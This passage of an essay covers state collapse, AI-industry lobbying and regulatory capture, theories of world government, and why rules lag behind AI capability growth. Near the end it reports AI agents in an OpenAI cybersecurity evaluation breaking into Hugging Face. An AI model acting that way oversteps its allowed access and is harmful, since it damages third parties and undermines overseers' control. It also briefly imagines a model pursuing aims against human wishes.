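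Bennett ran the simulation 32 times. About 30 per cent of states collapsed from within, and neighbours annexed the rest. Larger states were more likely to collapse from within, and all of the largest empires did. The simulation accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in where large states existed over the 3,000 years.

The simulation's rules come close to assuming that the largest empires fall from within, which makes that result much less surprising. A simulated state can end only through conquest or civil war, and its warriors keep multiplying until one of these happens. An empire too big for its neighbours to conquer must therefore reach the 85 per cent threshold eventually. Bennett's nomads can threaten empires but can't conquer them, although the real Mongols conquered all of China.

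Much of the timing also follows from the model's assumptions. Leaving aside deaths in battle and newly conquered land, the growth rule takes a warrior class from 1 per cent of capacity to 85 per cent in about 470 years, and from 28 per cent to 85 per cent in about 200. Bennett reports similar figures, around 500 years for the first states and 200 for their successors, which start with more warriors. Successors would last about 150 years if the threshold were 75 per cent, and about 290 if it were 95 per cent. The 85 per cent threshold is a simple stand-in for a gradual loss of unity, so these lifespans are weak evidence about real states.

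The 30 per cent share and the match with the map are more informative, because no single rule determines either. When Bennett removed the nomads, very large states did not appear, which supports Turchin's view that pressure from the steppe helped create them. The simulation does badly for Europe after 500 CE, where it produces a few giant empires instead of the many smaller states that existed. It also treats every state as equally competent, so it can't show whether better institutions would have prevented the civil wars.

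Modern economies create new positions in a way Bennett's farming states could not, but Turchin thinks the number of candidates can still outgrow the number of positions. In 2010 he predicted that political instability in the United States would peak around 2020. The prediction looks good in hindsight, but it is a single forecast of a fairly common kind of event.

### Kemp on extraction

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* gives inequality a larger role. In Kemp's account, elites extract more and more of what everyone else produces. The poor become sicker and less willing to defend the state, while the rich buy officials and compete with each other for status. The state still looks imposing, but like Tainter's societies it can no longer survive a serious shock. Kemp is more concerned than Tainter with who loses and who benefits, and argues that many ordinary people were better off after a collapse. One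 piece of evidence is that skeletons from western Europe became taller after Rome fell.

Heather's objection to Tainter's account of Rome also applies to Kemp's. The fall in population could also explain the taller skeletons. It left more land and livestock for each survivor, so people would have grown taller whether or not the old elite had exploited them.

Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017) raises a more general difficulty. It finds that inequality usually rose during long periods of stability and fell sharply only after mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. If so, almost any state that collapses after a long period of stability will have been very unequal, even if inequality did not contribute to its collapse. Kemp would need to show that unequal states fell sooner than more equal ones of the same age. Extraction probably weakened some states, but historians have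 too few reliable measurements of ancient inequality to say how many.

### Madison's case for a large republic

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that republics should be small. He thought that a large republic contains large fortunes and that its citizens sacrifice the common good to many private considerations. In a small republic, he argued, people see the public interest more clearly and abuses are less protected.

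James Madison argued the opposite in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), while trying to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. A faction can easily become a majority in a small republic, which has few distinct interests. A large republic has more of them, so a majority is less likely to share a selfish aim, and people who do share one will find it harder to discover each other and act together.

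Suppose debtors who want the government to print money have a 30 per cent chance of controlling any one of 13 states. If the states share a legislature in which seven must agree, and the debtors' chances in each state are independent, their chance of controlling the legislature is only about 6 per cent.

Madison's argument is a strong one against the idea that bigger governments are always easier to capture, but he was mainly worried about selfish majorities. He thought a selfish minority was less of a problem because the majority could vote it down. Stigler and Olson explained why the majority often doesn't bother. The size that keeps Madison's debtors from finding each other also keeps 100 million customers from organising over a loss of $2 each, while five companies can meet in one room. An industry with lobbyists in every capital also breaks the assumption that its chances of success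 in each state are independent. A large republic should therefore be well protected against mass movements with selfish aims but poorly protected against a small, rich industry.

### What AI companies want from Washington

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society early in 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asking whether the small, rich frontier AI industry had captured American policy. Most thought it had not, although many worried about its influence. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, such as the argument that regulation would let China win. The majority feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to harm competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry mattered little when a training run cost billions of dollars. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone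 working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' view is missing.

The companies have since greatly increased their spending on federal lobbying:

- In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report.
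- In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million.
- Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported.

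These sums are tiny for the companies but not for the government. In three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent the equivalent of three-quarters of what Congress allowed the American AI institute for all of 2024.

Election spending is larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and from investors. It supports light regulation and one national set of rules that would override state laws. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

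The industry doesn't behave like a single faction. Stigler's theory could explain both sides, because a large company might support strict rules to burden smaller rivals. But it might also support them because it thinks the technology is dangerous, and observers can't tell which motive it has from its position on a bill.

AI could also set off the competition for positions that Turchin describes. If models take over much of the work of lawyers, doctors and bankers, good jobs may disappear faster than people stop training for them. Those left without such jobs would have the education and connections to cause political unrest, though they would probably lobby long before they rebelled. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that professions and industries threatened by AI could try to capture a central regulator themselves. Under Peltzman's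 theory, a regulator pressed by both AI developers and these professions would give something to each. It might harm the public both by setting weak safety rules to please developers and by banning useful AI medical or legal services to please the professions.

### Who supplies the regulator's information

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, companies' information advantage and concentrated resources make the AI industry especially prone to capture. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have far more data than anybody else. An official who relies on a company's data may come to see the problem as the company does, without doing anything improper.

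Companies do not appear to be overwhelming American officials with technical evidence in their public comments on AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to American agencies. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from companies, and companies cited websites far more often than research.

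However, these comments are public, so a company has little reason to include its most valuable information when it can raise anything in a private meeting. Counting citations also doesn't show which comments changed an official's mind. Tran and colleagues conclude only that there is little sign of capture through comments alone, and note that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

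*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of industry influence in news reports around major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, including methods that tobacco, drug and oil companies had used, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but showing capture would also require evidence that they succeeded and that the public was worse off as a result.

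### When the industry loses

AI companies have lost several important fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year California and New York both enacted laws on frontier AI, although parts of the industry opposed them. These defeats were partial, since California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after heavy lobbying, and New York's governor negotiated changes to that state's bill before signing it. The outcomes fit Peltzman's model, in which politicians give each side part of what it wants, better than Stigler's.

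The industry's spending also had poor results in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law, in a Democratic primary for Congress, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she also lost.

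The networks' spending may have bought influence even though they lost elections. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. That money could hardly affect who won, but it may have earned the goodwill of legislators who will vote on AI bills for years.

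On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Olson's theory helps to explain why such a rich industry lost. A data centre may raise its neighbours' electricity bills and use their water, so they have a strong reason to organise and can easily find each other. The risk from a dangerous model is spread over everyone, so people who turn out to stop a data centre near their homes may not turn out to support safety tests for AI models.

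## Why no single institution has governed the whole world

A dangerous AI model could harm people in every country, but no institution has ever had authority over every country. Even the British Empire, the largest in history, covered only about a quarter of the world's land, and Taagepera's curve doesn't reach a single world polity until around the year 4000. One explanation is that states grew large, and their people learned to cooperate, because they had rivals, which a world institution would not have. Another is that people in different places want different things from a government, so a government suits them less well as it covers more places.

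### Why cooperation needs competitors

Subjects who dodge taxes and military service do better than those who don't, so free riding should spread within any kingdom. Competition between kingdoms counteracts this. In a simple example, half of a continent's many kingdoms have an army. In each generation the kingdoms fight in random pairs, a kingdom with an army always beats one without, and the winner imposes its institutions on the loser. A kingdom without an army can survive only if it meets another like it, so the share without armies falls from a half to a quarter, then to a sixteenth, and then to less than half of one per cent. Researchers call this selection between groups. It stops once one kingdom rules the whole continent, because no neighbour is left to conquer it if its army and courts decay.

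Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, apply this reasoning to the global environment. They describe a ratchet that has run since before our species existed. Groups that learned to hunt together, and later to irrigate fields or burn coal, grew and spread, and their size then let them exploit their surroundings even harder. Human groups are now about a hundred million times larger than they once were. The argument rests on four observations:

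1. Over very long periods, human institutions develop through competition within a population of groups.
2. Looking after the atmosphere or the oceans will probably require institutions that cover the whole planet.
3. Institutions for managing a resource tend to appear only after a society has grown to the same scale as the resource. Countries fine polluters at home more heavily than they fine each other, for example.
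4. Competition among groups smaller than the planet favours those that take more from it.

This process could produce good global institutions only if there were many global societies, each with its own planet, so that the well-run ones could outlast the others. Waring and colleagues call this the "population structure problem". They suggest that societies may voluntarily extend their cooperation until they can manage the planet together, or may fight ever more directly over its resources, which would favour the most aggressive. They think the second outcome has more momentum, but say they lack the evidence to judge how realistic it is.

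Most of the evidence for selection between groups comes from case studies. In Maine, for instance, fierce competition between gangs of lobster fishermen seems to have strengthened cooperation inside each gang. Waring and colleagues call their theory "new and untested".

Waring and colleagues also allow some exceptions. They expect little from trade and cultural exchange, which have also helped to spread fossil fuels, but they note that people have foresight, which the existing models leave out. Countries reached the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement without any competition between planets. Limiting climate change also takes far less cooperation than merging humanity into a single society would. Waring and colleagues suggest using competition to build cooperation, through carbon tariffs and climate clubs like the one Nordhaus proposed.

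These exceptions deserve more weight than the paper gives them. By its figures, there are about 200 countries and each lasts about 250 years, so fewer than one ends in a typical year. That is too few to explain most of what governments have learned in the past century. For example, the Australian state of Victoria made drivers wear seat belts in 1970, and many countries soon did the same because they could see that fewer people were dying in Victoria.

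This kind of copying still needs several governments, because some have to try a rule while others do without it. If every country adopted the same AI law on the same day, nobody could tell what would have happened without it. A world institution could avoid much of this problem by testing its rules in a few countries first.

### Empires at the edge of the steppe

The history of empires gives some support to the idea that rivals made states grow. Turchin (2009), in *A theory for formation of large empires*, counts more than sixty mega-empires before 1800. In an earlier version of the paper, he reports that over 90 per cent of them began where farmland met the steppe.

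In Peter Turchin's "mirror-empires" model, nomads raid farmers, and the farmers unite to defend themselves. A united farming state is richer but harder to rob, so the nomads unite too, which forces the farmers to build an even larger state. China fits this model well. The Qin dynasty unified the country in 221 BC, and within about a decade the Xiongnu nomads to its north had formed an empire.

According to Turchin's *Can Math Explain History*, most anthropologists and archaeologists credit agriculture for the rise of large states. Farming was surely necessary, but it can't have been enough, since people in New Guinea farmed for thousands of years without forming a large state. Steppe nomads weren't strictly necessary, because the Inca built an empire of about two million square kilometres on a continent without horses. The 90 per cent figure would be weaker evidence that nomads mattered if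 most of Eurasia's good farmland lay near the steppe, though Bennett's simulation produced very large states only when it included the nomads.

### The cost of being far from the government

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) explains the size of countries without appealing to war. A large country can share the cost of its government among more taxpayers, but its people also differ more, so more of them live under policies that don't suit them. A simple version of the model places people along a line, where distance from the capital represents how badly the government's policies suit them.

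In a simple model, a million people are spread evenly along a road 1,000 kilometres long. The road is divided into one or more countries, each with its capital in the middle. Each government costs $200 million a year, however many people it serves. Every kilometre between a person and their capital costs that person $1 a year.

| Cost per person | One country | Two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | $200 | $400 |
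| Distance from the capital, on average | $250 | $125 |
| Total | $450 | $525 |

People would be $75 better off on average in one country, but a majority would vote to split it. The split would bring everyone in the outer quarters of the road 250 kilometres closer to a capital, which is worth $250 to each of them, for $200 in extra tax. They are half the population, and another 5 per cent live near enough to them to gain as well. The other 45 per cent would lose, and someone who lives beside the old capital would lose $450. The split would still win because each person has one vote, regardless of how much they stand to lose.

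With *N* equal countries, the average cost per person is *Nk* + *D*/(4*N*). Here *k* is the cost of one government divided by the whole population ($200), and *D* is the cost of living a full road's length from the capital ($1,000). The total is lowest when

*N* = ½√(*D*/*k*)

Majority voting settles near

*N* = √(*D*/2*k*)

which is about 41 per cent higher. In the example the formulas give 1.1 and 1.6, or one country and two after rounding.

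If the road is the whole world, one government is the cheapest arrangement as long as *D* is less than eight times *k*. But a majority will vote to break it up once *D* is more than four times *k*. So when *D* is between four and eight times *k*, voters would dissolve a world government even though it is still the cheapest arrangement.

Later models support the idea that voting produces too many countries. Goyal and Staal (2004) found that voting tends to under-represent people near the new border, who lose the most from separation. The usual remedy is compensation. The 1995 version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* describes a system of transfers that would keep too many countries from forming, and many countries subsidise remote regions partly to keep them content. To do the same, a world government would need the power to tax rich countries.

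The model is unrealistic, because people's opinions don't line up along a road, and wars and colonial officials have drawn far more borders than voters have. But it predicts that democracy will lead to secessions, and that freer trade will make small countries more viable, because they can sell to the whole world without governing it. Both predictions fit the period since 1945, in which membership of the United Nations has nearly quadrupled.

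*Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, by Alesina and Spolaore, argues that the threat from rivals favors large countries, because they can defend themselves at a lower cost per person. This advantage matters less when war becomes less likely, so the paper predicts that countries will then break up. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up within a few years of the end of the Cold War, although nationalism and economic failure also contributed. A world government would never have this advantage, since it would have nobody to defend its citizens against.

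### Kant, Wendt, Deudney and Hanson

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that reason required states to leave their lawless condition, as individuals had, and submit to common laws. In theory this meant a world republic. But states didn't want one, so he settled for an alliance to prevent war, which he called a "negative surrogate". He also feared one power absorbing all the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that the result would be a "soulless despotism" that finally decayed into anarchy.

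Control loss makes the decay plausible, but it weakens the case for the despotism. A government whose orders lose force on the way to distant provinces will struggle to oppress people there unless it has a better means of enforcement, which AI might supply.

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, reaches the opposite conclusion. By a world state he means a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He argues that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and will keep struggling until they get it, while arms races make the struggle steadily more destructive. He describes five stages, each of the first four unstable:

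1. States recognise no limits on what they may do to each other, and live under constant threat of conquest.
2. They accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars, which get costlier as weapons improve.
3. They settle disputes peacefully, but have no duty to help a victim if one state turns aggressive.
4. They all promise to defend each other, but any of them can leave and rearm.
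5. They hand the right to use force to a common authority, which can hold even great powers to the rules.

Wendt guesses that the last stage, a world state, will arrive in 100 to 200 years. It could look like a more complete European Union extended to the whole world, and would not need a single army or leader. He answers Kant's worry about despotism by pointing out that powerful states can already kill foreigners without having to account to them, which is a kind of despotism too. He also thinks a world state that denied its members equality would be unstable.

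Wendt claims too much when he calls a world state "inevitable". He allows for any number of setbacks as long as the world eventually recovers from them, so nothing that happens in the next century could refute him. His argument also holds only if humanity survives long enough. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a world state forms and a 0.25 per cent chance that a war ends civilisation for good. There is then a 20 per cent chance that the war comes first and a world state never forms.

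Wendt acknowledges that a world state would have no outsider to define itself against, but suggests that it could define itself against its own violent past, as modern Germany partly does against the Nazi state. This might give people a shared identity, but it wouldn't replace competition from other states, which can conquer a badly run province or attract its taxpayers. Germany, unlike a world state, still has neighbours that compete with it.

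Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees with Wendt that nuclear weapons have made a world of fully independent states too dangerous. But in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) argues that neither of the traditional ways of forming a larger state can now produce a world state. States used to grow by conquest, but nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy an enemy and hard to conquer one. States also used to unite against outside threats, but the Earth as a whole faces none. Deudney wants governments to place binding restraints on each other without creating a world state. For instance, a global agency might hold part of the launch codes for every nuclear weapon and release them only under agreed conditions.

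Arms control is the closest practical example of a system of mutual restraint between states, and its record is discouraging. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, reports that its achievements have been unravelling since about 2000. He blames states for failing to maintain the agreements, rather than arms control itself. But this distinction is not very reassuring, because a system of mutual restraint depends entirely on states to maintain it.

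In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig argues that only the United States could set up the liberal order Deudney has in mind, and that Russia and China would refuse to join an order that America controlled. He concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war could end the nuclear danger for good, but he admits that states would reject a world government that one of them dominated. Governments that already distrust weak international agencies would have even more reason to fear a strong one.

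In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compares governments to large computer programs. After years of changes, a program's parts become so entangled that engineers eventually throw it away and write a new one. Legal codes also grow more complicated and harder to change. As outside competition weakens, insiders have more freedom to fight over the spoils and entrench themselves.

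When an empire decayed in the past, another state usually took over its land. If a world government decayed, there would be no other state to replace it. Hanson argues mostly by analogy, and some of his analogies fit better than others. By his own account, a company's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, although older companies grow more slowly. He presents the decay of world government as a risk to investigate, and in *Beware Competent World Govt* he worries more about a world government that works well but has bad values.

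The decentralised world state Wendt describes is a partial answer to Hanson. If member countries kept their own armies, courts and tax offices, they could carry on after the centre failed. But those armies would also help a powerful member break away, so letting members keep more would make a world government's collapse less harmful but more likely.

### Whether a shared danger can replace a rival

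In 1987 President Reagan told the UN General Assembly that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. Climate change, nuclear war and dangerous AI threaten everybody, so they might seem able to unite the world in the same way.

Deudney doubts that shared dangers will unite the world under one institution, because most of them are unintended results of what everyone does, with no hostile group behind them. Countries that cooperate against these dangers also gain no advantage over those that don't. A kingdom that neglected its army lost its land to one that hadn't, but a country that cuts its emissions gets the same climate as one that doesn't.

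The new and terrifying danger of the atomic bomb did not unite the two main powers in 1946. A report for the American government proposed an international agency that would inspect atomic facilities everywhere and gradually take over America's atomic materials. According to Craig, President Truman's advisers feared that the Soviet Union would cheat, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was inadequate. The Baruch Plan, the version the United States put to the UN, let America keep its bombs until inspections were fully in place and removed the Soviet veto over punishment. Stalin saw it as a plan for American supremacy. Both governments understood how destructive the bomb was, which made each less willing to let the other have it alone.

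Rivals can cooperate against a shared danger when neither gains by holding back. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. A country that vaccinated its people protected them whatever its rival did, and eradicating the disease put neither side at a military disadvantage.

AI has something in common with both the aliens and the bomb. A model that pursued its own aims against human wishes would resemble an outside enemy much more than a warming atmosphere does. Governments might unite against it if they recognised the threat in time. Until then, each is likely to see AI mainly as an advantage that its rival must not get first, as Truman and Stalin saw the bomb.

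### A world government or a narrow agreement

Most of the obstacles to a world government come from the number of things it would have to decide. The Alesina–Spolaore model treats government as a single package, but countries can share one service and run the rest themselves. Sharing makes sense when a service has high fixed costs and people want much the same thing from it. Testing whether AI models can help make biological weapons is a good candidate, because its costs are mostly fixed and hardly anyone in any country wants strangers to have that help. Regulating what chatbots may tell children about religion or politics is a bad candidate, because people disagree about what the rules should be.

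A narrow agreement also needs fewer members. One that limited the training of the most capable models could start with just the American and Chinese governments. Other governments would have little say over a risk their citizens share, which is a serious objection to leaving them out for long. Waring and colleagues similarly advise solving the most pressing global environmental problem first and then moving on to the next.

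Craig's argument is the strongest reason to doubt that a narrow agreement would be enough. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so he thinks that any body able to guarantee that nobody had them would need the powers of a state. Training a frontier model currently takes a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide, so an agreement on training might work with limited powers of inspection. But the finished weights fit on a few hard drives, and an authority that had to find every illegal copy would need the power to search almost any computer in the world. That might be the one task in AI governance that requires a world government, and governments will face it if they wait until dangerous weights are already in circulation.

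## Why rules arrive later than the technology they govern

Governments often wait before they regulate a new technology, and some of the delay is unavoidable. A bill has to get through committees, votes and negotiations, then officials write the detailed rules, and companies need time to comply. Meanwhile, engineers keep changing the technology the bill describes. Law therefore changes more slowly than technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem.

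When a technology is new, a government could easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

American companies, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923, but the US government started to phase it out only in the 1970s. By then, oil companies and carmakers had long since designed their refineries and engines around it. The last filling stations to sell it for cars, in Algeria, stopped in 2021. Ignorance explains only part of the delay. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924 and some doctors warned about the fumes, but the industry paid for much of the later research.

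A legislature that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would be regulating a technology it didn't yet understand. Gathering evidence takes time, so the obvious cure for each problem, legislating faster or waiting to learn more, makes the other worse.

### How far AI moves while a rule is on its way

If a rule takes *T* months to arrive and the relevant capability doubles every *d* months, then by the time the rule applies the capability has grown by a factor of

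2^(*T*/*d*)

The best-known candidate for *d* comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that human experts have also done and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage of METR's November update, gives a more recent figure of four months. Some abilities were still growing exponentially in that update.

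| Delay | Example | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | METR runs its tests on a new model | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| 16 months | The EU's postponement of rules on high-risk uses of AI | 5 times | 16 times |
| 22 months | From the fall of Lehman Brothers to the main American banking reform | 9 times | 45 times |
| 39 months | From the proposal of the EU's AI Act to its publication | 48 times | 860 times |

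Seven months is the fairer doubling time for the last row, because most of that period came before the recent speed-up. At that rate, if a legislature proposed a law when models could do one-hour tasks, they could do tasks that take more than a working week by the time the law was published. At the four-month rate, they could do tasks that take about five months.

The calculation needs only the doubling time, which is more robust than METR's estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time were off by 10 per cent in either direction, the growth over 16 months would be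 between 12 and 22 times.

A bigger worry is that the tasks are narrow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do worse on messier work. Models also do worse at judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

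Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. If Naam is right, *d* is longer for ordinary research than for benchmark tasks, and the table overstates how far behind a rule would be.

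Other evidence suggests that *d* may be shrinking. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so 16 times would become 256. The four-month figure may already include some of this speed-up, so it would be wrong simply to halve it. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

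Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Growth in capability also doesn't measure how much more dangerous models become or how much worse a rule fits them. A ban on governments scoring citizens by their social behaviour works just as well when models improve, while a list of the abilities that make a model dangerous may need rewriting within months.

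### The EU's seven years

The EU's AI Act has taken longer than any comparable law. Most of the dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text, which enters into force on 1 August |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply, at first without fines |
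| May 2026 | The Council and Parliament adopt the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones some of the rules |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus apply |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply (originally August 2027) |

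Much of the delay came after the politicians had agreed. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and relies on technical standards to spell out how a company can meet them. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, so the EU had a reasonable case for postponing the rules.

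The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included rules for high-risk systems but none for general-purpose models. The duties on developers of general-purpose models still came first, beginning to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, while the first high-risk rules will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The general-purpose duties fall on a few developers, whereas the high-risk rules have to work for every company that sells AI to a hospital, bank or employer. How quickly a rule arrives seems to depend more on the number of situations it must cover than on how early the work began.

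Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time and that its changes are more cosmetic than real. In Raposo's view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and a new date doesn't fix that. This is a fair criticism of the high-risk rules, but the Omnibus did more than delay. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that it also simplified the duties of smaller organisations and extended the bans to uses such as sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented. Those bans applied about six months after adoption. The EU can act fairly quickly when a rule is narrow and hardly anyone opposes it.

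### Nineteen days in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

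If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 11 per cent in 19 days, so the pacing problem barely arose. The government could move this fast because it already had the power, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had exempted most export-control decisions from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments, and from most court challenges.

Those exemptions are also why acting quickly had drawbacks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A normal licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, but here a developer can't be sure which abilities will prompt an order or what it must change to have a model restored. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to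 release information about the framework.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help attackers. But the government could publish its criteria, and how many times it has applied them, without describing any dangerous ability. If it doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike, and a company may gain more from good connections than from making its model safe.

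Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It lasted about 15 months, less than half the time the EU took to turn its proposal into law. The EU's Act is much harder to repeal, whether its rules turn out to be good or bad.

### Whether a crisis would help

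Many people who doubt that governments will act on AI in time expect a disaster to push governments into acting. Chatham House's 2026 case studies look at three earlier crises to find out when disasters have this effect.

The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 is the most encouraging example. Governments coordinated bank guarantees and emergency lending, then introduced stricter banking rules and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. Chatham House attributes this to four conditions: all the major economies suffered together, central banks and finance ministries already existed, experts understood how the panic was spreading, and a few officials had the authority to act.

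In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to such attacks, but little changed internationally because no international body was responsible for responding to them.

COVID-19 was by far the worst of the three, with more than seven million recorded deaths, but Chatham House thinks it produced few lasting international mechanisms. A worse disaster evidently doesn't guarantee more reform. During the pandemic, governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the WHO had no power to compel anyone.

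With three cases and four conditions, the study can't show which conditions matter most. Its more useful finding is that crises speed up the use of existing powers but rarely create new ones. The response to the 2008 financial crisis supports this. Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the banks 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the Treasury was ready to spend it. The Dodd–Frank Act, which rewrote the rules for banks, took 22 months, and regulators then needed years to fill in the details. Twenty-two months is fast for a law of that size, but if AI models' horizons doubled every four months, regulators would by then face models with horizons 45 times longer than those that caused the crisis.

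AI has already had a small crisis. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". METR published an independent investigation in August. In September, two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

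Chatham House's conditions gave little reason to expect much more. The cause was unusually clear, but one company suffered most of the damage, and no American agency is permanently responsible for investigating AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board is for air crashes.

The lawsuit is the most interesting part of the response because it doesn't depend on a new AI law. Courts have long held people responsible for harm that they should have foreseen and could reasonably have prevented. This duty still applies as models improve, and it gets stricter without new legislation, because a developer whose agents have broken into one company will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the next break-in. But courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, and a case may take years, which is tolerable for harms that a company can pay for but much less so for a catastrophe.

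### Rules that keep up

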